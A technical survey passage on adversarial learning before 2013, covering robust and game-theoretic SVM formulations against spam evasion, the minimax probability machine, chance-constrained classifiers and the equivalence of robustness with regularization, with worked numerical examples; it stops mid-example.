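# Game-theoretic and robust-optimization models of adversarial learning before 2013

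## A classifier whose inputs an opponent can change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and most learn to do this from labelled examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. Adversarial learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with opponents who want the classifier to be wrong and can alter its inputs. Between about 2002 and 2012, researchers in optimization and machine learning developed mathematical models of this situation. Some models find the classifier with the smallest loss under the worst possible change to the input within a fixed limit. Others treat the opponent as a player with his own objective and look for an equilibrium between the two sides.

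Spam became the standard example. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how simple statistical filters worked well at first, but spammers then learned to pad their messages with innocent words and break up the telltale ones with stray punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and the spammers moved on to new ones. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same pattern in credit-card fraud, network intrusion and web search, where site owners rearrange pages and links to climb the rankings. Methods for data that drift over time already existed, but they do not let the drift depend on the classifier, whereas a spammer's changes do.

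Here the opponent edits emails before they reach a filter that has already been trained. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, calls this evasion, the usual name, and contrasts it with poisoning, where the opponent tampers with the training examples.

### How an ordinary filter learns

A linear classifier takes a list of numbers $x$, called features, which for an email might be word counts. It has a weight for each feature, collected in $w$, and an offset $b$. It computes the score $w\cdot x+b$ and answers "spam" if the score is positive. If the true label $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail, the product $y(w\cdot x+b)$, called the margin, is positive whenever the answer is right.

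Suppose a spam filter has only two features, the counts of "prize" and "meeting", with weights $1$ and $-1$ and offset $-0.5$. A spam email that contains "prize" twice has score $2-0.5=1.5$, which is positive, so the filter stops it. If the spammer adds "meeting" twice, the score falls to $-0.5$ and the email gets through.

Training needs a measure of how badly the filter does on each example. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-\text{margin})$, is a workable substitute for counting mistakes and never falls below the mistake count. Brückner (2012) notes in the doctoral thesis *Prediction Games* that minimizing the mistake count itself is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large problems. The hinge loss is 0 for the original spam email above and 1.5 for the padded one. It is also positive for correct answers with a margin between 0 and 1.

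The support vector machine, or SVM, minimizes the sum of the hinge losses plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr)$$

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, date the support vector machine to 1992 and trace its roots to 1963 work by Vapnik and Lerner. The penalty term is the regularization, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without regularization, training tends to fit chance features of the training examples, and the filter does worse on new mail.

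When a straight boundary cannot separate the classes, an SVM can use a kernel. The best $w$ is always a weighted sum of the training examples, so the score of a new email depends only on its inner products with them. A kernel is a similarity function $k(x,x')$ that replaces those inner products and equals an inner product in some other feature space, possibly one of infinite dimension. The boundary is then straight in that space and curved in the original one. Kernels can make an opponent harder to model, because a spammer edits the emails themselves, and a simple limit on those edits may have no simple form in the kernel's space.

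Ordinary training assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution, which would make old emails a fair sample of new ones. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, point out that spammers violate this assumption by writing message templates designed to get a low score from popular filters. Networks of hijacked computers fill in the templates and send them. The distribution of future mail therefore depends on the current $w$.

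### The worst allowed change

Most of the models answer this with one change to the SVM formula. For each training example $x_i$ the modeller fixes an uncertainty set $U_i$ of changes that could befall it, and charges the learner for the worst of them:

$$\min_{w,b}\ r(w)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{\delta_i\in U_i}\ \max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\bigr)$$

Here $r(w)$ is a regularization term, which may be zero. This is a min-max problem in which the adversary performs the inner maximization over $\delta_i$.

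For a linear classifier the inner half has a short answer. A change $\delta$ moves the score by $w\cdot\delta$, so the adversary wants the $\delta$ that moves it furthest the wrong way. Suppose the spammer may add or remove two words in all. His best plan is to spend both changes on the word with the largest weight, up or down, which lowers the score by $2\max_j|w_j|$. In general, if the limit is $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ in some norm, the greatest possible fall is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where

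$$\|w\|_*=\max\{w\cdot\delta:\ \|\delta\|\le 1\}$$

is the dual norm. The worst-case hinge loss is then $\max(0,\,1-\text{margin}+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)$. For the two-word filter that gives $1-1.5+2=1.5$, the loss of the padded email. Now halve both weights and drop the offset. The original spam has margin 1, still with no loss, but two changes can lower its score only by 1, and the worst-case loss falls from 1.5 to 1. Ordinary training sees no difference between the two filters on this email. Min-max training prefers the second.

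The opponent alters future emails, but these are not available for training, so the formula alters the training examples instead. Brückner and Scheffer's group warns against confusing the two, and its learner keeps a regularization term because the altered training set is still not the test set. The notation can mislead readers. Loiseau, for example, lists a 2012 SVM by Zhou and colleagues under poisoning, probably because its formulas modify training points, though it was meant to catch opponents who avoid detection.

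The modeller also has to decide which examples may change. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary can change only the malicious examples, so a legitimate email would have $U_i=\{0\}$. Many robust classifiers let every example change, which suits measurement noise better than spam. The modeller must also choose whether each example has its own set of allowed disturbances or all examples share one. Xu and colleagues call the first kind "box-type" and object that it allows the worst disturbance on every example at once, which makes the classifier too cautious. With a shared set, the maximum moves outside the sum, and a larger disturbance to one example leaves less for the others. Their objection is a good one for random noise but weaker against a spammer, who can change thousands of emails together by rewriting a template.

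### Convex programs and their duals

A minimization problem is a convex program when the function to minimize is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never dips below the graph, and the set of permitted choices has no dents or holes. In such a problem, a solution that no small step can improve is the best one overall, and standard software finds it reliably. SVM training and the min-max problem above are both convex programs. The min-max problem is convex because the hinge loss is convex in the weights for each fixed change, and the largest of a set of convex functions is also convex.

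The condition that no allowed change lowers the score by more than $t$ is hard to enforce directly because it requires one inequality for every allowed change, and there are usually infinitely many. The way around this is to use the dual, a companion minimization problem whose permitted solutions each give an upper bound on the maximum of the original problem. For linear programs, whose objective and constraints are all linear, the lowest bound from the dual equals the maximum whenever a maximum exists.

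In the spam example the dual sets a price $p$ on one word change. The price must be at least $|w_j|$ for every word $j$, and the aim is to make the total, $2p$, as small as possible. With weights $1$ and $-1$ the lowest price is 1 and the ceiling is 2, the same fall of 2 that the spammer can achieve. So the infinitely many inequalities hold exactly when there is some $p$ with

$$2p\le t,\qquad p\ge |w_j|\ \text{ for every } j.$$

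The learner adds $p$ to the unknowns and solves a single minimization problem that no longer includes the adversary. Nearly every min-max model of the period depends on some version of this step.

*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) covers the general case. The robust version of a linear program is again a linear program if the uncertainty set has flat sides. If the set is an ellipsoid, it is a second-order cone program, which is somewhat harder but can also be solved with good software. The robust version of an arbitrary convex problem, however, is intractable. Modellers therefore have a strong reason to give the opponent powers that keep the problem solvable, and the method does not check whether real spammers have those powers.

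### Three kinds of game

The min-max formula describes a game in which the learner moves first and the adversary tries only to maximize the learner's loss. Other games can have different solutions, even with the same numbers. Suppose an email provider can release a narrow filter, which looks for a few strong signs of spam, or a broad one, which catches more disguised spam but also blocks some legitimate mail. The spammer can send his message plain or disguise it, which takes effort and spoils the sales pitch. In this invented example, each cell gives the provider's loss, then the spammer's, and each wants to minimize their own.

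| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow filter** | 1, 5 | 6, 2 |
| **Broad filter** | 2, 5 | 4, 6 |

In a zero-sum game one player's loss is the other's gain, so the learner ignores the spammer's real costs and assumes he will choose whatever is worst for the filter. The learner's worst-case loss is 6 with the narrow filter and 4 with the broad one, so it releases the broad filter and expects a loss of 4.

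In a Stackelberg game the learner still commits first, but the spammer then acts in his own interest. Against the narrow filter he disguises his mail, since 2 is less than 5, and the learner's loss is 6. Against the broad filter he sends plain spam, since disguise is not worthwhile (6 against 5), and the learner's loss is 2. The learner therefore chooses the broad filter, as before, but expects half the loss, because the worst-case model included a disguise that the spammer had no reason to use.

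In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only his own choice, which makes it the natural solution when both choose at the same time. No cell of the table is an equilibrium. If the learner uses the narrow filter and the spammer sends plain mail, the spammer switches to disguise, the learner switches to the broad filter, the spammer goes back to plain mail, and the learner returns to the narrow filter. There is an equilibrium only if the players randomize. The learner then uses the narrow filter one time in four, the spammer sends plain mail two times in three, and the learner's average cost is about 2.67. Each player's probabilities depend on the other's costs, because they must leave the other indifferent between his two options. Loiseau derives the same pattern for a network defender who can monitor or not and an attacker who can attack or not. The defender's monitoring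 rate depends only on what the attacker gains from success and loses when caught.

Which game fits depends on the application. Brückner suggests simultaneous play for filtering outgoing mail, where a provider blocks a careless sender's account before he can learn much about the filter. A vendor who ships a filter to customers at regular intervals is closer to a Stackelberg leader, since spammers can study each version until the next release. Even so, Brückner and colleagues regard a fully informed opponent as a pessimistic approximation, because providers do not publish their defences. They also argue against the zero-sum assumption, because a fraudster's goal of making money from stolen accounts is not the exact opposite of a provider's goal of stopping spam without losing real mail.

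### Two traditions

The worst-case approach long predates spam filtering. In the mid-twentieth century, Abraham Wald, a founder of statistical decision theory, proposed ranking decisions by their worst outcomes. Robust optimization applies that rule to optimization problems with uncertain data. According to *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015), Soyster published the first study in 1973. He guarded against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once, which is safe but often overly cautious. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and separately El Ghaoui and colleagues, revived the subject in the late 1990s by using ellipsoidal sets of possible data values, as fast algorithms for the resulting convex programs became available.

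Speed was a large part of robust optimization's appeal. In a portfolio problem with ten risky assets, Bertsimas and colleagues solved 600 robust versions in under ten minutes, while eight exact versions with a probability constraint took about 5.2 hours. Their survey also describes Bertsimas and Sim's less cautious alternative to Soyster's method, which protects a constraint against errors in at most $\Gamma$ of its $n$ uncertain numbers. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the constraint fails with probability at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}$. With $n=100$ and $\Gamma=30$, this bound is about 1.1%, even though all 100 numbers may be wrong. A spammer's edits are neither independent nor symmetric, so the bound doesn't apply to them, and the constraint is guaranteed to hold only for changes inside the uncertainty set.

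The other tradition came from people who ran filters and fraud detectors. They knew that opponents adapt, and mostly responded by rebuilding their systems by hand. When Dalvi and colleagues proposed a systematic method in 2004, they knew of no earlier one.

The early robust classifiers came from optimization research. Lanckriet and colleagues and El Ghaoui and colleagues developed them first, followed by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Shivaswamy and colleagues, and Trafalis and Gilbert, who were mostly concerned with noisy data. Globerson and Roweis, Teo and colleagues, and Dekel and Shamir studied more specific changes to the input. Brückner and Scheffer introduced separate cost functions for the two players, and Zhou and colleagues returned to worst-case models, with spam and fraud as the intended applications.

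| Year | Authors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Lanckriet and colleagues | Minimizes the worst-case error probability, given only each class's mean and covariance |
| 2003 | El Ghaoui and colleagues | Minimizes the worst-case loss when each input lies somewhere in a known box |
| 2004 | Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Uses chance constraints: each noisy example must fall on the right side with a stated probability |
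| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues | Adapts a naive Bayes filter to a spammer who seeks the cheapest successful disguise |
| 2006 | Shivaswamy and colleagues | Extends chance constraints to missing and uncertain inputs |
| 2006 | Globerson and Roweis | Trains an SVM against the deletion of its most useful features |
| 2007 | Trafalis and Gilbert | Trains an SVM against bounded errors in each input |
| 2007 | Teo and colleagues | Trains against the worst of a list of known transformations |
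| 2008 | Dekel and Shamir | Trains against missing and corrupted features |
| 2008 | Xu and colleagues | Shares one disturbance budget among all examples and recovers the ordinary SVM |
| 2009 | Brückner and Scheffer | Gives the adversary his own costs and seeks a Nash equilibrium |
| 2011 | Brückner and Scheffer | Lets the adversary respond to the finished classifier, as a Stackelberg follower |
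| 2012 | Brückner and colleagues | Corrects the 2009 conditions for a unique Nash equilibrium and adds a Nash SVM |
| 2012 | Zhou and colleagues | Trains an SVM against worst-case changes to malicious examples within a set range |

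## Support vector machines for data known only within bounds

Measurements contain errors, and a classifier that treats them as exact may misclassify an example. Early robust SVMs model the true input as $x+\delta$, where $x$ is the recorded input and the error $\delta$ has length at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm, and are trained against the worst such error. The same formulation covers an opponent who can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$, because that change can do no more damage than the worst measurement error.

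As with the spammer's word changes, the worst error lowers the margin of a linear classifier by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm. The label makes no difference, because if $\delta$ is an allowed error, so is $-\delta$. The choice of norm decides which weights are dangerous. Take $w=(3,4)$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an example with label $+1$:

| Limit on the error | Worst error | Dual norm of $w$ | Fall in margin |
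|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most 0.1 | $(-0.06,-0.08)$ | $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ | 0.5 |
| Each feature off by at most 0.1 | $(-0.1,-0.1)$ | $3+4=7$ | 0.7 |
| Absolute errors add up to at most 0.1 | $(0,-0.1)$ | $\max(3,4)=4$ | 0.4 |

If each example has its own bound $\varepsilon_i$, training becomes

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2+\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)-\varepsilon_i\|w\|_*\ge1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge0,$$

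where $\xi_i$ is the loss on example $i$. This is still a convex program, and with the Euclidean norm it is a second-order cone program. The other two norms in the table need only linear constraints, so training remains a quadratic program (a convex quadratic function to minimize, under linear constraints), like the ordinary SVM.

The robust SVM finds the same boundary as the ordinary SVM when a straight boundary separates the classes, no losses are allowed, and every input has the same Euclidean error bound $\varepsilon$. Dividing the constraint by $\|w\|$ shows that each example must lie at least $\varepsilon+1/\|w\|$ from the boundary. This adds the same $\varepsilon$ to the required distance for every example, so the boundary with the widest gap is still the best. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds the distance from that boundary to the nearest example, there is no solution. The robust model changes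 the boundary when the classes overlap, or when some inputs or features are less reliable than others. *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Torkamani, 2016) summarizes a result of Xu and colleagues for a different case, in which all examples share one budget and the dual norm becomes a penalty on the weights.

### Intervals and ellipsoids

Trafalis and Alwazzi (2003), in *Robust optimization in support vector machine training with bounded errors*, studied bounded errors in a linear-programming version of the SVM and ran preliminary tests on toy and real data. Trafalis and Gilbert (2006), in *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines*, covered bounded errors in both classification and regression, where the output is a number. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis (2003) built a classifier for data in which each feature of each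 example is known only to lie within its own interval.

Intervals suit data with an explicit tolerance. If feature $j$ of example $i$ may be off by $r_{ij}$, the worst error pushes every feature to the harmful end of its range and reduces the margin by $\sum_j r_{ij}|w_j|$. A feature with a wide range reduces the margin a lot unless its weight is small, so training moves weight towards the reliable features. Replacing each $|w_j|$ with an extra unknown $u_j$, where $u_j\ge w_j$ and $u_j\ge-w_j$, keeps the problem a quadratic program. Requiring the constraint to hold at every corner of the box formed by the intervals gives the same answer, but with 30 features a box has more than a billion corners.

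The weakness of intervals is that they let every feature be wrong in the worst direction at once. An ellipsoid can rule that out. It contains all errors with $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\le\gamma^2$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ sets the shape and $\gamma$ the size. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, derive the worst case by substituting $v=\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius $\gamma$. The change in score becomes $(\Sigma^{1/2}w)\cdot v$, and its largest value is

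$$\gamma\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}w\|=\gamma\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the error, the square root is the standard deviation of the score, so the classifier must keep each example at least $\gamma$ standard deviations on the correct side of the decision boundary.

Suppose two sensors each have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the classifier uses the difference of their readings, so $w=(1,-1)$. Intervals of $\pm0.1$ lower the margin by 0.2. An ellipsoid with $\gamma=1$ and independent errors lowers it by 0.14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both sensors share a power supply, most of the error cancels in the difference and the margin falls by only 0.045. For a classifier that adds the readings, the same correlated errors lower the margin by 0.195, nearly as much as the intervals do.

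Other shapes give other programs. Shivaswamy and colleagues list polyhedra and convex hulls of finitely many points, which both lead to quadratic programs, along with curved families of image distortions, which need a much more expensive kind of program. For sets with no convenient formula they suggest sampling: draw $N$ points from the set and require the constraint at each. They quote a theorem of Calafiore and Campi under which the solution violates at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the unsampled constraints, with probability at least $1-\beta$, if

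$$N\ge2\left[\frac{d}{\epsilon}\ln\frac1\epsilon+\frac1\epsilon\ln\frac1\beta+d\right],$$

where $d$ is the number of unknowns. With $\epsilon=0.1$, $\beta=0.01$ and ten weights, that is 573 points. For a filter with a thousand word weights it is about 48,000 points for each training email, which makes sampling hopeless for text unless a tighter bound is available.

### Knowing only means and covariances

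The minimax probability machine needs less information. In *Minimax Probability Machine*, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues assume only that the mean and covariance matrix of each class are correct. They seek the boundary with the highest accuracy guaranteed for both classes under every distribution with those means and covariances.

The whole method rests on a bound for a single number. Let $Z$ have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and ask how often it can reach some $t>0$. For any $c\ge0$, $Z\ge t$ implies $(Z+c)^2\ge(t+c)^2$. Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity reaches a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$, then gives

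$$\Pr(Z\ge t)\le\frac{\sigma^2+c^2}{(t+c)^2}.$$

The best choice is $c=\sigma^2/t$, which makes the right side $1/(1+d^2)$ with $d=t/\sigma$. No smaller bound is possible, because a variable that equals $t$ with this probability and $-\sigma^2/t$ otherwise has the right mean and variance. At three standard deviations the bound is 10%, while a Gaussian variable gets that far about 0.13% of the time. The distribution that reaches 10% is unusual, with a small error in the harmless direction 90% of the time and a large harmful error otherwise.

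Lanckriet and colleagues use a many-dimensional version of this bound. If the boundary lies at least $\gamma$ standard deviations from the mean of a class, measured along the score, the classifier is right on that class with probability at least $p=\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$. So $\gamma=\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Let the classes have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and covariances $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$. The requirements are

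$$w\cdot\mu_++b\ge\gamma\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_+w},\qquad -(w\cdot\mu_-+b)\ge\gamma\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_-w}.$$

Adding them removes $b$. Since rescaling $w$ and $b$ together does not move the boundary, one can also fix $w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)=1$. Making $\gamma$ as large as possible then means solving

$$\min_w\ \sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_+w}+\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_-w}\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)=1,$$

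which is a second-order cone program, and the best $\gamma$ is one divided by the minimum.

With a single feature, the boundary can be calculated by hand. Suppose one class has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the other has mean 6 and standard deviation 1. Then $\gamma=6/(2+1)=2$, so the boundary is at 4, two standard deviations from each mean, and the guaranteed accuracy is 80%. A boundary at 3, halfway between the means, would be only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of the wider class, and the guarantee would drop to 69%. If both classes are Gaussian, the best boundary is still at 4, but the predicted accuracy rises to 97.7%. Lanckriet and colleagues prove that, in general, the Gaussian assumption changes the stated accuracy but not the hyperplane.

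They tested the machine on one artificial dataset and four real ones, training on 90% of the examples and testing on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. All figures in the table are percentages. "Bound" is the guaranteed accuracy $p$, and the kernel columns use a Gaussian kernel.

| Dataset | Linear: bound | Linear: test accuracy | Linear SVM | Kernel: bound | Kernel: test accuracy | Kernel SVM |
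|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 83.6 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Breast cancer | 84.4 | 97.2 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Ionosphere | 63.3 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 91.5 |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2 | 73.8 | 70.1 | 33.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Sonar | 62.4 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 86.7 |

The machine was about as accurate as an SVM, better on some datasets and worse on others. The distribution-free bound on its accuracy held in every case but was far too low, and on the diabetes data it guaranteed less than 50%. Converting the linear bounds back to standard deviations and treating them as Gaussian gives predicted accuracies of roughly 98%, 99%, 91%, 75% and 90%. These are all too high, by one or two points on most of the datasets but by five on ionosphere and fifteen on sonar.

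Lanckriet and colleagues also point out that the guarantee assumes the means and covariances are exact, although they are only estimates. The longer journal version, *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002), addresses errors in these estimates. An opponent can violate the assumption far more than estimation error does. A spammer who adds innocent words to every message moves the mean of the spam class, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

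### Requiring each example to be right with high probability

The minimax probability machine throws away the individual examples once it has their means and covariances. A chance-constrained SVM keeps them and treats each one as uncertain. Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola (2004), in *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, assumed Gaussian uncertainty, and the same three researchers extended the method to any distribution in 2006. In place of the usual constraint on example $i$ they require

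$$\Pr\bigl(y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge1-\xi_i\bigr)\ge p,$$

where $x_i$ is now random with mean $\bar x_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$. (In the 2006 paper $\kappa$ stands for this probability in the main theorem, although some of the earlier formulas have $1-\kappa$ in its place.)

The margin is a single random number with mean $y_i(w\cdot\bar x_i+b)$ and standard deviation $\|\Sigma_i^{1/2}w\|$. If it is Gaussian, its mean has to exceed $1-\xi_i$ by $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. If only the mean and covariance are available, the bound from the previous model applies, and the factor is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In both cases the chance constraint becomes

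$$y_i(w\cdot\bar x_i+b)\ge1-\xi_i+\gamma\,\|\Sigma_i^{1/2}w\|.$$

This is the same ellipsoid constraint, except that $\gamma$ now depends on a probability. Shivaswamy and colleagues show that the solution has the form of an ordinary SVM trained on the worst point of each ellipsoid instead of its centre.

For 90% probability the distribution-free factor is $\sqrt{0.9/0.1}=3$ and the Gaussian factor is 1.28. If every feature has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1, and $\|w\|=2$, then the standard deviation of the margin is 0.2. The classifier needs an extra margin of 0.6 in the distribution-free case and 0.26 in the Gaussian case. An example with average margin 1.3 satisfies the Gaussian constraint with no loss and misses the other by 0.3. The gap grows quickly with the required probability:

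| Required probability | Factor, any distribution | Factor, Gaussian | Extra margin, any distribution | Extra margin, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 90% | 3 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 9.95 | 2.33 | 1.99 | 0.47 |

Ben-Tal and colleagues (2011) narrowed this gap with Bernstein bounds, which use more information than a mean and a covariance, such as the range of each feature's error. The simplest bound of this type shows the gain. If the errors are independent, average to zero and never exceed $r$, then

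$$\Pr(w\cdot\delta\ge t)\le e^{-t^2/(2r^2\|w\|^2)},$$

so the extra margin need only be $r\|w\|\sqrt{2\ln(1/(1-p))}$. Let every error be $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal chances, which keeps the standard deviation at 0.1. The extra margin is then 0.43 at 90% and 0.61 at 99%, where the covariance-only bound asks for 1.99. Like Bertsimas and Sim's bound, this one needs independent errors and so gives no protection against a spammer.

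Shivaswamy and colleagues tested their version on data with missing features. They estimate the mean and covariance of each class, predict an example's missing features from the observed ones, and use the remaining uncertainty in that prediction as the ellipsoid. For example, if two features with standard deviation 1 have a correlation of 0.8, and the observed one is 2 above its mean, the method fills in the other at 1.6 above its mean, with a standard deviation of 0.6. It treats observed features as certain. The prediction depends on the class, which is unknown for a test example, so the method fills in the missing features once for each class and keeps the version that is further from the boundary, measured in standard deviations.

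In one experiment they deleted 75% of the pixels from half the training images and all the test images of handwritten 3s and 8s. The robust classifier made fewer errors than an SVM trained on the images with the missing pixels filled in. They ran similar tests on heart disease, ionosphere and sonar data, with half the feature values missing from 50% or 90% of the training examples. On these data, they report that with a suitable $\gamma$ the robust classifier had an error rate very close to that of an SVM trained and tested on complete data.

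The results are curves of error against $\gamma$. Picking the lowest test error on a curve overstates the method's accuracy, because in practice $\gamma$ has to be chosen beforehand. Two of the three error measures also come from the model itself. The worst-case measure, for example, counts an example as wrong if any part of its ellipsoid crosses the boundary, which the robust classifier was trained to avoid. The plain error rate on filled-in test examples is the fairest of the three. The missing pixels were also chosen at random, and an opponent who deletes the most useful features poses a harder problem.

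Kernels are also a problem here, because the SVM's dual would need kernel values at worst-case points that are not yet known. Shivaswamy and colleagues instead describe each example by its similarities to all the training examples and place the uncertainty on those similarities. They either assume the same spread in all directions or estimate the spread from the example's nearest neighbours. The resulting program is convex, but a bound on errors in the similarities is not equivalent to a bound on errors in the pixels.

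### Assuming the most favourable noise

Bi and Zhang, in *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty* (2004), start from the same bounded errors and draw the opposite conclusion. They reason that noise has moved the recorded inputs away from the true ones, so the classifier should fit the true inputs, wherever within the bounds these might be. Their method, total support vector classification, looks for the weights and the errors together, and picks for each example the error that makes it easiest to classify. By the same argument as before, with the Euclidean norm, the margin now gains $\varepsilon_i\|w\|$:

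$$y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\varepsilon_i\|w\|\ge1-\xi_i.$$

For an example with margin 0.8, an error bound of 0.1 and $\|w\|=2$, the ordinary hinge loss is 0.2, the worst-case loss is 0.4, and the loss in Bi and Zhang's model is 0. In their model, an input with a very wide error bound can always be moved to the correct side, so it has little or no influence on the boundary, whereas in the worst-case model it has the most influence.

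Changing that one sign also makes the problem nonconvex. For an input at the origin with $b=0$ and no loss allowed, the constraint becomes $\varepsilon\|w\|\ge1$. A long enough weight vector and its opposite both satisfy this constraint, but their midpoint, zero, does not. The same sign change occurs in the formulation of Shivaswamy and colleagues if the required Gaussian probability is below 50%, because the factor $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is then negative and the required margin shrinks as the noise grows.

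Bi and Zhang train an ordinary SVM, shift every example by its full error bound towards the correct side, and repeat with the shifted examples. Shivaswamy and colleagues note that this kind of procedure reaches only a local optimum. For linear classifiers, Bi and Zhang give a better method, which limits the length of $w$ to at most $W$ and replaces $\varepsilon_i\|w\|$ with the constant $\varepsilon_iW$. This makes the problem convex and gives the same solution as long as the best $w$ has length $W$. Yang's later doctoral thesis on SVMs with uncertain inputs returned to a cone program with a unique solution.

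For their main experiment Bi and Zhang drew points in a square, labelled them by which side of a known boundary they fell on, and then added noise, with extra noise for some of the points nearest the boundary. The test set had 10,000 clean points. They also classified handwritten digits as odd or even after rotating each image by a random angle of up to 8 degrees. These are the average error rates over 50 trials:

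| Problem | Training examples | Ordinary SVM | Bi and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary | 20 | 8.9% | 6.1% |
| Straight boundary | 150 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Circular boundary | 20 | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| Circular boundary | 150 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Rotated digits | 100 | 24.35% | 23.00% |
| Rotated digits | 500 | 18.91% | 16.10% |

The method did better throughout, and its advantage on the artificial data was largest when there were few examples to average out the noise. But in that experiment only the training data were noisy. A method that discounts doubtful examples should do well on clean test inputs, since it only has to recover the original boundary. With a spam filter, however, the inputs it has yet to see are the ones that will be altered. Bi and Zhang's model would treat a padded spam email in the training set as a distorted version of a more obvious spam message, and so would learn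 little from the padding.

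## When robustness and regularization are the same thing

Regularization and robust training both keep the weights small. For some losses and uncertainty sets they solve the same optimization problem, so an ordinary regularized model is already the best defence against one particular adversary.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, credit the first study of this question to El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*. Least squares fits a list of $m$ target values $y$ with $X\beta$, where $X$ has one row per example and one column per feature, and $\beta$ holds the weights. El Ghaoui and Lebret assumed that the data contain unknown errors of bounded size, and minimized the worst-case length of the residual $y-X\beta$. Suppose only the inputs contain errors, collected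 in a matrix $\Delta$ whose squared entries add up to at most $\rho^2$. Then

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\|_2=\|y-X\beta\|_2+\rho\|\beta\|_2.$$

The errors can move the predictions by a vector of length at most $\rho\|\beta\|_2$, and they lengthen the residual most when that vector points directly away from the targets. For example, with one feature with values 1 and 2, targets 3 and 3, and weight 1, the residual is $(2,1)$, with length 2.24. With $\rho=0.5$, the worst errors lower the feature values by 0.45 and 0.22, and the residual's length grows to 2.74.

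El Ghaoui and Lebret interpreted their method as Tikhonov regularization, which statisticians call ridge regression. Ridge regression squares both terms, but the two versions have the same solutions once the coefficient is adjusted. A practical advantage of the robust version is that $\rho$ is the size of an error in the data, so anyone who knows how accurate the measurements are can work out the penalty. If instead every entry of $X$ has an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared residual is exactly the ridge regression objective, $\|y-X\beta\|_2^2+m\sigma^2\|\beta\|_2^2$.

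### One budget for the whole training set

In the 2009 journal version of their SVM paper, Xu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for classification. Their adversary may change every training example, but the sizes of the changes must add up to at most $c$. If no straight boundary separates the two classes, then

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^m\max\bigl(0,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\bigr)$$

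has the same solutions as

$$\min_{w,b}\ c\|w\|_*+\sum_{i=1}^m\max\bigl(0,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr).$$

The min-max problem has no regularization term, so the penalty comes entirely from the adversary.

The proof fixes a classifier and shows that the adversary can add exactly $c\|w\|_*$ to its total loss. Changing example $i$ by $\delta_i$ lowers its margin by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, so its hinge loss rises by no more than that. Since the sizes $\|\delta_i\|$ add up to at most $c$, the total loss rises by at most $c\|w\|_*$. The adversary reaches this limit by using the whole budget to lower the margin of one misclassified example. That example already has a positive loss, so its loss rises by as much as its margin falls. Because the classes are not separable, every classifier misclassifies at least one example, and the argument works for all of them.

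Suppose $w=(1,-2)$ and the adversary's changes are measured by their largest coordinate. The dual norm is $1+2=3$. Compare an adversary who may change each of three examples by 0.1 with one who has a shared budget of 0.3:

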